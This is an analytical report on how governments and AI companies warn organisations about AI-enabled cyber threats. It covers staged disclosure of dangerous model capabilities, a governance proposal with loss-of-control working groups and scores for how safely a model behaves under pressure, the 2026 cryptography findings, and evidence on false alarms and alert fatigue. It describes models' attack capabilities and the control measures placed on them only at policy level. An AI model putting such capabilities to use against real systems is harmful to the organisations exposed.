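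The 2026 warnings about AI and computer attacks all recommended much the same basic measures. The Five Eyes agencies also said that leaders must be confident their controls will work during a real incident (quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*), which gives boards a useful test.

The warnings agreed less well on urgency. In June the Five Eyes agencies spoke of months, and in August the companies also gave organisations only months to prepare, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In November the NCSC forecast an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. These statements are compatible because they concern different events, but a busy director could easily conclude that the danger had receded since the summer. Patching deadlines also differed. The British target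 was hours, while the shortest American deadline was three days.

Agencies could address both the Swiss findings and Sandman's objection by agreeing on the action and its deadline while disagreeing openly about the forecast. In a joint notice, all five agencies might ask for a dangerous flaw to be fixed within three days. Four might say they expect serious attacks within a year, and the fifth might explain why it expects them later.

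### Telling some people first

An issuer also has to decide who hears about a danger before the public does. Security researchers have long used *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* for software flaws. The person who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately, and the two agree on a deadline for a fix, often 90 days. The finder publishes when the fix is ready or the deadline passes. Either side may publish sooner if attackers start using the flaw or if word gets out, as it did before the PHP fixes.

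A dangerous AI capability is harder to handle this way, because no single manufacturer can fix it. The company can restrict its own model, but the weaknesses that the model could exploit are spread across thousands of organisations. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a system for this problem. ("Dual-use" capabilities are those that can serve both attack and defence.) It has three roles:

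- **Finders** discover the capability. They include company staff, government evaluators and independent researchers.
- **A coordinator** in government receives their reports, decides which matter and passes them on.
- **Defenders** act on the reports. They are mainly government agencies and AI companies, in working groups with a named lead agency for each type of risk.

The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public. In the proposal's cyber example, a company finds before release that its model has an attack capability, and the government and AI developers use that capability to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

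A shorter version, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), puts the coordinator in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The coordinator would have 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. The memo warns that an independent researcher may publish a dangerous capability online too soon, or that a company may tell nobody because it fears regulators or the loss of trade secrets.

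Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed said that nobody had defined dangerous capabilities precisely enough. Without a precise definition, companies that feared punishment for staying silent might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while others might hold back reports they thought the law did not protect.

The proposal also covers getting information to government in much more detail than getting it to a hospital. The working groups could include private companies, but somebody would still have to decide when to tell a water company or a small manufacturer about the danger.

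### The two-layer proposal of July 2026

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) builds on the same three roles and borrows from the bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Its proposal covers models that companies use internally, because the most capable versions usually appear there first and few laws apply to them.

The proposal's first layer is a government clearinghouse with separate working groups for cyber attack, biological and chemical risks, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group would agree on its emergency steps in advance and would be independent of the companies that report to it. Companies would report in a standard format that gives defenders the evidence without forcing companies to reveal trade secrets.

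The second layer sets how strictly a company must control a model, using three scores. *Effective Compute-at-Risk* estimates how much damage the model could do:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the effective computing power used in training. *A* measures how independently the model can act, and *R* measures how many users and systems it can affect, both on a scale from 0 to 1. *Cumulative Red-Team Hours* counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model, weighted by their independence and access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 100 hours by a fully independent tester with full access count as 100, but the same hours through the public interface count as 20. The *Alignment Robustness Score* measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A high potential-damage score or a low robustness score would lead to stricter controls, such as cutting the model off from networks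 or requiring an outside audit.

The weighting of test hours would help a warning body, because it shows whether a reassuring result comes from thorough or brief testing. ECAR is less suitable because Mehta measures *A* and *R* against the most independent and most widely used models of the day. An unchanged model's score therefore falls as other models advance, even though it is as dangerous to a hospital as before.

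The other obstacle is legal. The 2024 proposals relied on an executive order to make reports mandatory, but that order is no longer in force. Mehta acknowledges that neither the Bureau of Industry and Security nor CAISI has the power to demand reports of AI incidents, so the system would have to begin as a voluntary pilot.

### The EU's qualified alert

The EU has put one part of such a system into law. Under Article 90 of its AI Act, a panel of independent scientific experts can send the European Commission's AI Office a *qualified alert* about a general-purpose AI model. It can do so if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with "systemic risk". The alert must give the panel's reasons and the relevant facts. The Commission may then demand information from the company, test the model itself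 or, if necessary, require the company to restrict or withdraw it.

The panel's main advantage is its independence, since its members neither sell the model nor answer to a minister. But a qualified alert, despite its name, is a request for the regulator to investigate. Article 90 doesn't require anyone to tell the public or the organisations at risk, so the panel could issue an alert without any hospital hearing about the danger. Somebody would also have to pass the information to the security agencies that write to organisations. The Act does require providers of systemic-risk models to test them and report serious incidents, but Mehta points out that tools a company builds purely for its own use remain largely outside the rules.

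### The cryptography findings of 2026

The most important test of staged disclosure so far concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves identity online. Anthropic and OpenAI handled three sets of findings differently.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave details of improved attacks on two algorithms because the attacks affected no systems in use. On 30 November the company published a theoretical attack on the type of mathematics behind some *post-quantum* standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. This time it showed the work to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing it, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

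The companies did not publish the third set, which affected cryptography in use. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that they had been discussing it privately with the US government since the summer. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government secrets and breaks other countries' codes, told operators of classified and military systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, it joined two other US bodies in saying that the findings posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

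Both statements can be true, because replacing cryptography takes years and should start well before an attack is practical. But readers struggled to reconcile them, and the NSA had not said which systems were affected (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

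Outsiders then tried to supply the missing details, and Soghoian (2026) collected their conflicting readings in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that both main types of web encryption, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the notices. The software developer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's list of algorithms that the problem was probably in a widely used set of elliptic curves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is responsible for the civilian standards, published a short statement that named no algorithm.

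Because of the confusion, organisations could not confidently follow both the NSA's guidance and Cloudflare's. The NSA suggested a larger version of RSA as a stopgap for systems that could not yet move, while Cloudflare advised assuming that RSA was affected too.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to calm things down. They said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when, and that the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. They withheld their methods and exact discovery dates, and still named no algorithm. They also said they would move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. Because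 the move will cost them money, it is stronger evidence of how seriously they take the problem than how they describe it. The US government's deadline for completing the same change is 2035.

### Early warning or delay

Holding back the method was clearly right, because publishing it would have helped attackers while nearly every organisation was still exposed. VandeHei reports that officials also feared China might steal the work. The argument for delaying the warning itself is weaker. Secrecy about a flaw like those in PHP gives the maintainers time to write a fix, but the replacement cryptography already existed, so organisations could start switching to it as soon as they heard.

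This example uses invented figures to show how waiting can increase the risk. Suppose organisations need 24 months to move after a public warning. Each month, hostile researchers have a 1% chance of finding the weakness, which rises to 1.5% once they learn from a warning that there is something to find. If the agency warns at once, the chance that they find it before the move is complete is 1 − 0.985²⁴, or 30%. If the agency waits six months, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁶ × 0.985²⁴, or 34%. Waiting is worthwhile only if quiet preparation in those six months shortens the later move by at least four months. That might happen if the agency spends the time helping banks and software suppliers to prepare, rather than debating how to word the announcement.

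An early but vague warning has drawbacks too. Soghoian fears that panic will push organisations into rushed upgrades that take important systems down. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) says the 5 December statements were partly meant to prevent that panic. But their vagueness caused much of it, and may have hidden little from skilled attackers, who could read the NSA's list as closely as Valsorda did.

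The agencies had three things to disclose: that a weakness existed, which systems it affected, and how to exploit it. They could have released them separately, for example like this:

| Who is told | What they learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| Government evaluator and security agency | Everything, including the method | Within days of the discovery |
| Standards bodies, a few outside experts and major suppliers | The systems affected, and enough to check the finding | Once the evaluator has confirmed it |
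| Everyone | That the weakness exists, which systems it affects and what to do | When people have something useful to do, or after 90 days at the latest |
| Researchers in general | The method | When most important systems have moved |

A leak or a real attack would trigger the public warning immediately. The 90-day limit is a proposal, and officials could extend it if they explained why to an independent reviewer. Without a limit, an agency could keep finding reasons to delay. Naming the affected systems helps attackers narrow their search, so the agency should have its instructions ready before naming them.

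The choice of coordinator matters as much as the timetable. VandeHei argues that only the NSA has the skill to handle an encryption crisis, and it did publish sooner than the companies expected. But many cryptographers distrust it, because an agency that breaks codes can benefit from keeping a weakness secret. Soghoian wants NIST to speak for the government and outside cryptographers to be free to explain the findings. His arrangement would be better for public warnings, even if the NSA still did much of the technical work.

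Officials may try to slow the research as well as the publication. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to the Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), although VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. The NSA is also considering a rule that would give it the first look at any significant finding. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates hold for cryptography, the pause has already used up most of the lead. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger, and the companies' statement cites the cryptographer Goldwasser's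 view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries. Delaying publication can protect people while they repair their systems, but a research pause also delays the discovery of other flaws.

### Why biology is harder

Staged disclosure would be harder still for a model that helped people to make biological weapons, because companies and governments have fewer established channels for such findings. Someone who finds a software flaw can write to the manufacturer or to a national security agency that has handled thousands of similar reports. But there is no manufacturer to tell about a model's unexpected ability to design pathogens, and the finder may not know which part of government is responsible. Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted a named lead agency for each type of risk partly for this reason.

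The remedy is also slower. In O'Brien and colleagues' biological example, improvements to an open-source design tool make it meaningfully better at designing pathogens. As with open-weight models, nobody can recall such a tool, so governments would have to track its progress and gradually develop countermeasures. A vaccine or new detection system can take far longer to develop than a software update, so officials need to hear about the capability earlier.

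A public warning about biological capabilities would also be less useful, because hospitals have no way to protect patients that is as quick as disconnecting an exposed server. Only a small group could act on an early report, including public health laboratories, vaccine developers and companies that make DNA to order. They should hear first and in detail. If every hospital received a detailed notice, most staff couldn't act on it, and anyone planning an attack would learn which model to try.

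## Keeping repeated warnings from being ignored

Anyone who issues AI warnings will have to issue many, because models keep improving and attackers keep finding new flaws. Officials often fear that readers will tire of the warnings. This is called "warning fatigue", but the term covers at least four different problems, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

*Distrust* sets in when the events warned of don't happen. *Habituation* is a weakening response to any repeated signal, even one that is always right. *Overload* means people receive more messages than they have time to deal with. *Inability to act* means people lack the resources or authority to respond. For example, a hospital's IT manager may read and believe every warning but have no money to replace an old server.

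| Problem | How it shows | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Staff read the alert, then wait for proof before doing anything | State the probability, give them a way to check, and explain what happened last time |
| Habituation | Staff dismiss the alert at a glance and cannot recall what it asked for | Change its appearance, and repeat it only when there is something new |
| Overload | Responses slow down as the volume grows, to good alerts as well as bad ones | Send fewer alerts, rank them, and send each only to those it concerns |
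| Inability to act | Staff agree with the alert and leave the system as it was | Provide money, people or an easier fallback |

A longer explanation may win back readers who distrust an agency, but it gives overloaded readers more to read. A more alarming tone doesn't help a manager who has no budget to act on the warning.

### False alarms in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz made the "cry wolf" effect a research subject with a 1984 book. In his experiments, he threatened volunteers with painful shocks and then cancelled the shocks. Each false alarm made the warnings less credible, according to *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* in Nautilus. But people outside a laboratory can look for other evidence, while the volunteers had little to go on except the experimenter's word.

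*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) studied false alarms with a new version of the road-salting task from Joslyn and LeClerc (2012). Students decided whether to salt roads on each of 60 simulated nights. Salting still cost $1,000, but the penalty for unsalted roads on a freezing night was now $5,000, so they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. The full results are in LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014).

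Each night, a computer advised the students whether to salt. It recommended salting when the chance of freezing was at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group, so the rate of false alarms differed between groups. Some students also saw the probability itself. The table shows the average expected cost per night of the students' decisions, so lower is better.

| Computer advises salting from | False alarm ratio | Cost with advice only | Cost with advice and probability |
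|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

The advice with the most false alarms led to the worst decisions. However, raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, the kind of change that Roulston and Smith's model supports, saved less than $20 a night, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding the probability to the 20% advice saved $59. Always following the 20% advice would have cost $920 a night, so adding the probability closed nearly half of the gap between what students did and the best they could have done. Students were also more likely to follow the advice when it included the probability.

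Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a similar pattern in a game of 100 rounds. In one version, players could pay 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100. Usually the best choice was not to pay, so acting on a warning meant breaking a sensible habit. When paying was the better choice, players who saw only a recommendation paid 62% of the time, those who saw only the probability of a loss paid 88% of the time, and those who saw both paid 82% of the time. Earlier false alarms weakened the response to both kinds of forecast, but more so when players had seen only a recommendation.

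The likely reason is that "pay now" looks wrong whenever no loss follows, while "an 80% chance of loss" allows for that outcome. In a second study, Bolton and Katok explained to players how they had worked out the recommendation, but this did not work as well as giving the probability. However, when the right choice was to do nothing, players who saw only the recommendation made that choice slightly more often (86%) than those who saw only the probability (81%). An agency should therefore give both the recommendation and the probability.

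In experiments with tornado warnings, people understood the likelihood better and trusted the warning more when it included a probability than when it showed only the warned area, according to PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*. Colour-coding caused several misunderstandings.

These experiments don't show what happens when almost every alarm is false. The false alarm ratio in LeClerc's study never rose above 68%, and security staff often face much higher ratios.

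### False alarms and real tornadoes

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the share varies from place to place. Researchers have compared how people behave in areas with different false alarm rates, but their results conflict.

The most worrying result comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which analysed tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, a false alarm ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. Deaths are a much better measure than what people say they would do. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether the victims had ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may be more dangerous for some other reason.

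For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by phone about what they had done in 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010, within weeks of each event. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most areas more than half of the warnings had been false. A county's actual false alarm ratio predicted what its residents did, but it did not predict how frequent they thought false alarms were once the researchers allowed for other factors.

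The results imply that when the ratio rose by 10 percentage points, the odds of taking any protective action fell by 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing fell by 39%. The odds are the chance that someone acts divided by the chance that they don't. People may learn from false alarms without keeping count of them. But everyone interviewed in a county shared the same ratio and the same storm, so the study in effect compares 17 counties, and a few unusual storms could have produced the pattern. Only 11% of the households in the sample took part.

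Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no cry-wolf effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States in 2016. On average, participants thought 39% of local warnings were false, but the actual average for their counties was about 87%. Neither the actual share of false warnings nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had acted. Those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people remember taking shelter for nothing. After a false alarm, people reported much more relief and no more anger than during the warning.

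However, the high false alarm ratios make this a weak test. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false, so there were few people with reliable warnings to compare them with. Lim and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Jauernic and Van Den Broeke in which people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

An agency that warns less often may still lose public trust, because it may miss more events. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to weaker intentions to respond to warnings. An online experiment by Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), described in Nautilus, suggests that the two errors affect behaviour differently. Participants decided over ten seasons how much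 to spend on protection, and they spent less when forecasts produced many false alarms. When forecasts missed many extreme seasons, they spent more because they stopped trusting forecasts of safe seasons.

False alarms probably weaken people's response to later warnings, but by less than in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. The size of the effect determines whether the agency in the earlier example should tell engineering firms to switch off their web systems at a 4% or a 20% chance of a break-in.

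Without data on firms, we can use the estimates from Trainor and colleagues instead. Suppose 85% of firms act when 30% of warnings are false. Using the estimate for any protective action, 69% would act when 78% of warnings were false. Warning at 4% would then be worth £2.5 million to each firm, compared with £2.3 million for warning at 20%. Using the estimate for sheltering, only 35% would act, and warning at 20% would be worth more (£1.8 million, compared with £1.3 million at 4%). False alarms may therefore reduce firms' responses most when warnings ask for the most disruptive actions, which is another reason to ask for easy actions first.

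Organisations may also notice false alarms more than residents do. Sheltering takes a family perhaps half an hour, but an emergency shutdown costs a firm a day's sales, and someone has to justify that loss to the finance director.

### Letting people check an alarm

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments with 256 students in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm was meant to sound when a container was faulty, and between 10% and 90% of alarms were true, depending on the group. Students had to order chemicals at the same time, and they earned money for doing both jobs well.

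In the first experiment, the students had no way to check an alarm. When only 10% of alarms were true, they eventually responded to about 16% of them. Because they couldn't tell true alarms from false ones, they would have made the most correct decisions by ignoring them all. That is the best strategy if a missed fault is no worse than a needless response, but it would be dangerous in a real plant, where a missed fault may kill someone.

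In the second experiment, students could check the container's data before deciding. A check took about eight seconds. Even when 90% of alarms were false, the students checked nearly all of them, and no student ignored 90% or more. They made the right decision on 98% of alarms. Nearly doubling the checking time, to about 14 seconds, made little difference.

Adding another task had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, students who also had to manage the plant's coolant ignored most alarms when only 10% were true, even though they could check them. Three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90%. Being able to check alarms can overcome distrust, but it works less well for people who are already overloaded. Checking also takes time from other work. In the groups where at most half of the alarms were true, students who could check completed about a fifth fewer chemical orders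 than students who couldn't.

For a security alert, the equivalent would be a quick test for the flaw in the reader's own system, or a list of traces an attacker would have left. A warning that "AI has changed the risk" gives readers nothing to check, so they can only decide whether to believe it.

### Habituation and overload

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured habituation by scanning volunteers' brains and tracking their eye movements while they looked at computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and partly recovered between days. In a three-week field experiment, people installing phone apps became less likely to heed warnings about the apps' permissions. The decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

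Hospitals show how an extreme number of alerts can lead people to ignore them. In one month, the monitors on 66 intensive care beds produced more than two million alerts, or about 1,000 per bed per day, according to PSNet's guide for clinicians, *Alert Fatigue* (2019, last reviewed in 2024). Clinicians override the vast majority of the warnings they get when ordering drugs, including "critical" ones. In one case, a teenager received 38 times the correct dose, largely because colleagues had advised the doctor to "just ignore the alerts".

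Most of these alerts have no clinical importance, so clinicians become both overloaded and distrustful. They have good reason to ignore most alerts, but they then also ignore the few that matter. PSNet recommends removing unimportant alerts, tailoring the rest to the patient, ranking them by severity and letting only severe ones interrupt clinicians. For example, a warning about a drug that harms the kidneys could appear only for patients whose test results show a high risk. A programme for doctors treating American veterans combined these measures with training, but only slightly reduced the number of alerts.

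Makers of medical alert systems hesitate to remove warnings because they fear being sued if a patient then comes to harm. Security agencies are also tempted to keep warnings in place. For example, officials had little incentive to lower America's terror alert level.

Readers can also opt out. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings, told Nautilus that someone who turns off phone alerts after too many missing-person notices may miss one about a deadly tornado. An office worker can similarly set up an email rule that files every agency bulletin unread.

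### The base rate in computer security

By mid-November 2026, the number of software vulnerabilities recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the figure for all of 2025. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of them, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, which draws on data from the security firm VulnCheck. If an agency had sent an urgent alert for each flaw, about 98.6% of the alerts would have been false alarms, or about 70 for each alert about a flaw that attackers used.

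Even a good filter raises many false alarms when real cases are this rare. The table compares sending an alert for every flaw with using either of two hypothetical filters. Both filters catch 90% of the flaws that attackers exploit, but they differ in how many other flaws they flag by mistake. The last column assumes a reader needs ten minutes to check each alert.

| Alerts go out for | Number of alerts | False alarm ratio | Checking time per exploited flaw |
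|---|---|---|---|
| Every flaw | 100,000 | 98.6% | 12 hours |
| Flaws that pass a filter with 5% mistakes | 6,190 | 80% | 49 minutes |
| Flaws that pass a filter with 1% mistakes | 2,246 | 44% | 18 minutes |

A filter that wrongly flags one harmless flaw in 20 produces four false alarms for each real one, a slightly higher false alarm rate than that of American tornado warnings. Both filters also miss 140 flaws that attackers exploit. Waiting for a confirmed attack, as CISA does before adding a flaw to its list, avoids nearly all these false alarms, but the alert comes too late for the earliest victims.

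These are false alarms only in that no attack followed. The flaws are real, and attackers may have ignored some of them because firms installed the fixes. They may still exploit others later. For any single firm, though, the ratio is worse than in the table, because a flaw that criminals use against someone else may never affect that firm.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4% while the total has more than doubled. A security team that receives an alert for every flaw therefore has the same proportion of false alarms as last year but more than twice as many alerts to read. A firm using products affected by 2% of the year's flaws would have received about 44 alerts a week, which would have taken more than seven hours to check. The less accurate filter would have reduced this to about three alerts and half an hour a week, but would have missed about three of the 28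 exploited flaws that concerned the firm. More accurate alerts would help, but AI has mainly made the overload worse.

Much of the published data on alert handling comes from companies that sell tools to reduce alerts. For an independent study, *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security monitoring centre staff and interviewed 21. Participants attributed many alarms to harmless causes rather than to faulty detection. For example, a tool might correctly report a large file transfer at midnight that turns out to be a scheduled backup. The 99% in the title is not a measured false alarm ratio, and the sample is too small to estimate one. But the interviews suggest that staff often need more information about their own organisation, which no national agency can put in an alert.

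### Near misses and warnings that worked

People don't agree on what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen, and 35% described a warning issued without good reason. The official statistics count both as false alarms, along with warnings for tornadoes that touched down just outside the warned area. Someone who saw such a tornado pass would probably call it a near miss and take the next warning more seriously.

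In computer security, people rarely see a near miss. If an attacker tries to break into a firm's web server an hour after the firm has fixed it, the firm may notice nothing and conclude that the warning was exaggerated. In the first days of the PHP emergency, most of the public evidence of attacks came from decoy servers. Such a warning looks false when an agency reports only the break-ins. Reporting the attempts as well shows that attackers were looking for unprotected servers.

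Brenda Mackie, who wrote a 2014 thesis on warning fatigue and Australian bushfires, argues in *False Alarms and Near Misses* that people who understand why a warning came to nothing will usually respond just as well to the next one. In this briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, Mackie distinguishes a single false alarm from repeated ones, and says that explaining them can make people more willing to accept both.

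An explanation is less likely to help if the same fault keeps happening. In Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people below a dam in Washington State, the dam-failure siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. The first time, in July 2020, people fled their homes and blocked the roads before learning that a crew had set it off by accident. The mayor told Nautilus that each time it sounded, he drove to the evacuation site on higher ground and found that "nobody's coming up". But the town's senior centre said that the false alarms had left it better prepared.

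A warning that people act on can also look false. Suppose 1,000 firms have a security flaw, and each has a 10% chance of a break-in if it does nothing. After a warning, 900 firms install a fix that works completely, which prevents about 90 break-ins. About ten of the other 100 firms suffer a break-in. The 900 firms have paid for the fix and seen nothing happen, and none of them can tell whether it was one of the 90 or so that the warning protected or one of the 810 or so that would have been safe anyway.

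Mackie compares this to fire insurance, which isn't wasted just because the house doesn't burn down. That is a fair defence of one warning, but an agency could use it to excuse any number of bad ones. Suppose an agency gives a 10% chance of attack on 50 independent occasions and no attack follows. If its estimates were right, the chance of that was about 0.5%, so it was almost certainly too pessimistic, unless the precautions prevented the attacks. To find out which, the agency needs to know what happened to organisations that took no precautions.

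### Whether the AI warnings of 2026 risk fatigue

Nobody has published a measurement of how readers' responses changed between April and December, so any judgement has to be based on the warnings themselves and on what organisations were doing before.

The national warnings have not caused overload on their own. Several countries together have issued about ten in eight months, far fewer than the 44 alerts a week in the example above. But the warnings reach people already busy with a record number of software updates, and evidence from the chemical plant experiment suggests that such people will be the first to skip a message they would otherwise have checked.

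I think widespread distrust is also unlikely so far, because the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, five months after the first warnings. Distrust will become more likely if the more urgent forecasts pass without visible harm. In June the Five Eyes agencies gave a timeline of months, and a director who expected a crisis by Christmas may take the next deadline less seriously. The agencies could limit the damage by publishing what they expected in June, what has happened since, and what they now think they got wrong.

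Habituation is a bigger risk, though not quite in the form that Vance and colleagues studied, since notices that arrive weeks apart leave plenty of time for attention to recover. But the warnings have repeated the call for urgency and nearly the same measures, so a manager who read the June statement could reasonably skim the December one. A new border or headline might get that manager to open the notice, but only new content would make it worth reading. The first line could read: "If you finished the June list, there is one new task: set a time limit for installing urgent fixes." An agency with no new task to add could update its standing advice instead of sending another warning.

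Inability to act is probably the most serious of the four problems. Some businesses had no 14-day deadline for updates, and some government departments had unfunded legacy systems, before anyone sent them AI warnings, so fatigue from those warnings can't be the cause. If these organisations still haven't acted by next spring, ministers should ask whether they had the staff and money to act on the last warning before concluding that the warnings need to be stronger.

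## Comparing designs for AI security alerts

Even an organisation with enough staff and money can act only on what a warning contains, and the warning's form limits what it can contain. An agency that wants to warn about AI can choose from six main forms. Some suit news that models have become more capable and others suit a flaw in one product, but none works well for both.

### How the six designs work

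**An open letter or joint statement** is meant to persuade directors to release money and staff. In June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies urged leaders to give their security chiefs "authority and resources", and listed five practical actions. They also called unsupported systems "strategic liabilities", a phrase that an IT manager could quote when asking the board to replace one. But their advice on patching was to "prioritise security updates accordingly", which doesn't help a manager with 60 pending updates decide which to install first. Six agency heads had to sign the text, so it was likely to be general.

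**An evaluator's technical post** gives a test result and its limits together, sometimes with advice. After testing Mythos in April, AISI recommended regular updates, access controls, secure configuration and logging, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The advice was sensible, but the test had not shown which of the four measures would have stopped the model. AISI could find out by running a range several times and adding one defence each time, which would support its advice with evidence that few other bodies could produce. For Zero Energy, AISI published the result and the NCSC published advice in a separate post on the same day. Most hospital managers will probably see neither post and will hear about the result from a headline.

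**A single national threat level** describes the danger to the whole country in one word or colour, as the American terrorism colours did. In computer security, the NCSC's guidance for periods of "heightened" threat is in effect a level with two settings. Officials can change a level in minutes, and every news programme can report it. But a national level gives every organisation the same warning, and the Zero Energy result changed the risk to the bank and the clinics in the earlier example by very different amounts.

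**A likelihood-and-impact matrix by sector** would give hospitals, banks and councils separate warning levels. The Met Office already uses such a matrix for regions. The NCSC did part of this for AI in 2024, when it judged that AI's effect on cyber threats would be "uneven" and compared types of attacker. A hospital needs a comparison of types of victim, which would require data from health services and insurers on past disruption.

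**A list of required fixes with deadlines** makes a warning close to an order. CISA's list is the best known, but the National Health Service (NHS) has a system better suited to hospital trusts, the public bodies that run English hospitals. When NHS England issues a high-severity alert, registered staff get an email, and a text message if they have asked for one. According to NHS England's *Respond to an NHS cyber alert*, each organisation should acknowledge the alert within 48 hours and complete its response within 14 days.

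NHS England's *Guidance for responding to an NHS cyber alert* sets out what trusts should do after receiving an alert. Staff first decide whether the alert applies to their trust. If it does, they report what they are doing, any obstacles and when they expect to finish. If they can't fix every system, a named person has to formally accept the remaining risk, and the trust should describe its temporary protections. NHS England contacts organisations that miss a deadline.

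The named person matters because an IT manager without a budget can use the form to pass the decision to someone who has one. These were the rules in May 2026. NHS England's *Board and executive assurance* announced new policies on high-severity alerts from September, so the time limits may have changed.

The NHS alerts are weaker at describing consequences. On 30 April, NHS Digital graded one flaw "Medium" in its public feed and added a sentence about which software functions an attacker might reach. The entry did not describe effects on wards or patients, so each trust had to work those out itself.

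**Direct notice** goes to organisations the agency knows are exposed. The NCSC's Early Warning service is free to any UK organisation with a domain name or fixed internet address. According to *New Early Warning service to help defend against cyber attacks*, subscribers can get a daily alert about signs of an attack and a weekly one about weaknesses that outsiders can see. The Department for Education's *Early warning service* says the alerts also cover login details found in data breaches. Canada runs a similar free service that is open to organisations of any size, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *National Cyber Threat Notification System*.

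Early Warning reaches only those who sign up, so the NCSC has started a second service, Proactive Notifications, for those who haven't. The security company that runs it looks for flaws from outside and contacts the owners of the affected systems, as Netcraft's *A Decade of Proactive Protection* explains. The NCSC says its own scanning works much like an ordinary visit to a website. The scanner requests a page and identifies the software version from the reply. That method can't find a forgotten server on a hospital's internal network. CyberMaterial reports that the pilot concentrates on UK internet addresses and won't cover every system or flaw.

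### The designs compared

In this table, **T** marks a judgement based on trials with organisations or website owners, and **P** marks one based on studies of the public, including simulations with students. Unmarked judgements are based on reasoning about how the designs work and on cases without a control group.

| | Letter to leaders | Evaluator's post | National level | Sector matrix | Fixes with deadlines | Direct notice |
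|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days for one country, months for several | Days or weeks after the test | Hours | Hours, once built | Hours after a fix or an attack | A day to a week after detection |
| Specificity | Low | High on the model, low on the reader | None | One sector | One product | One owner's system (**T**) |
| Stated uncertainty | Usually none | Good on the test, little on harm | None | Good if it prints ranges (**P**) | Little needed | Little needed if the owner can check (**P**) |
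| Named action | Topics more than tasks | General basics | None | One for each level (**P**) | A fix by a date | A fix on that system (**T**) |
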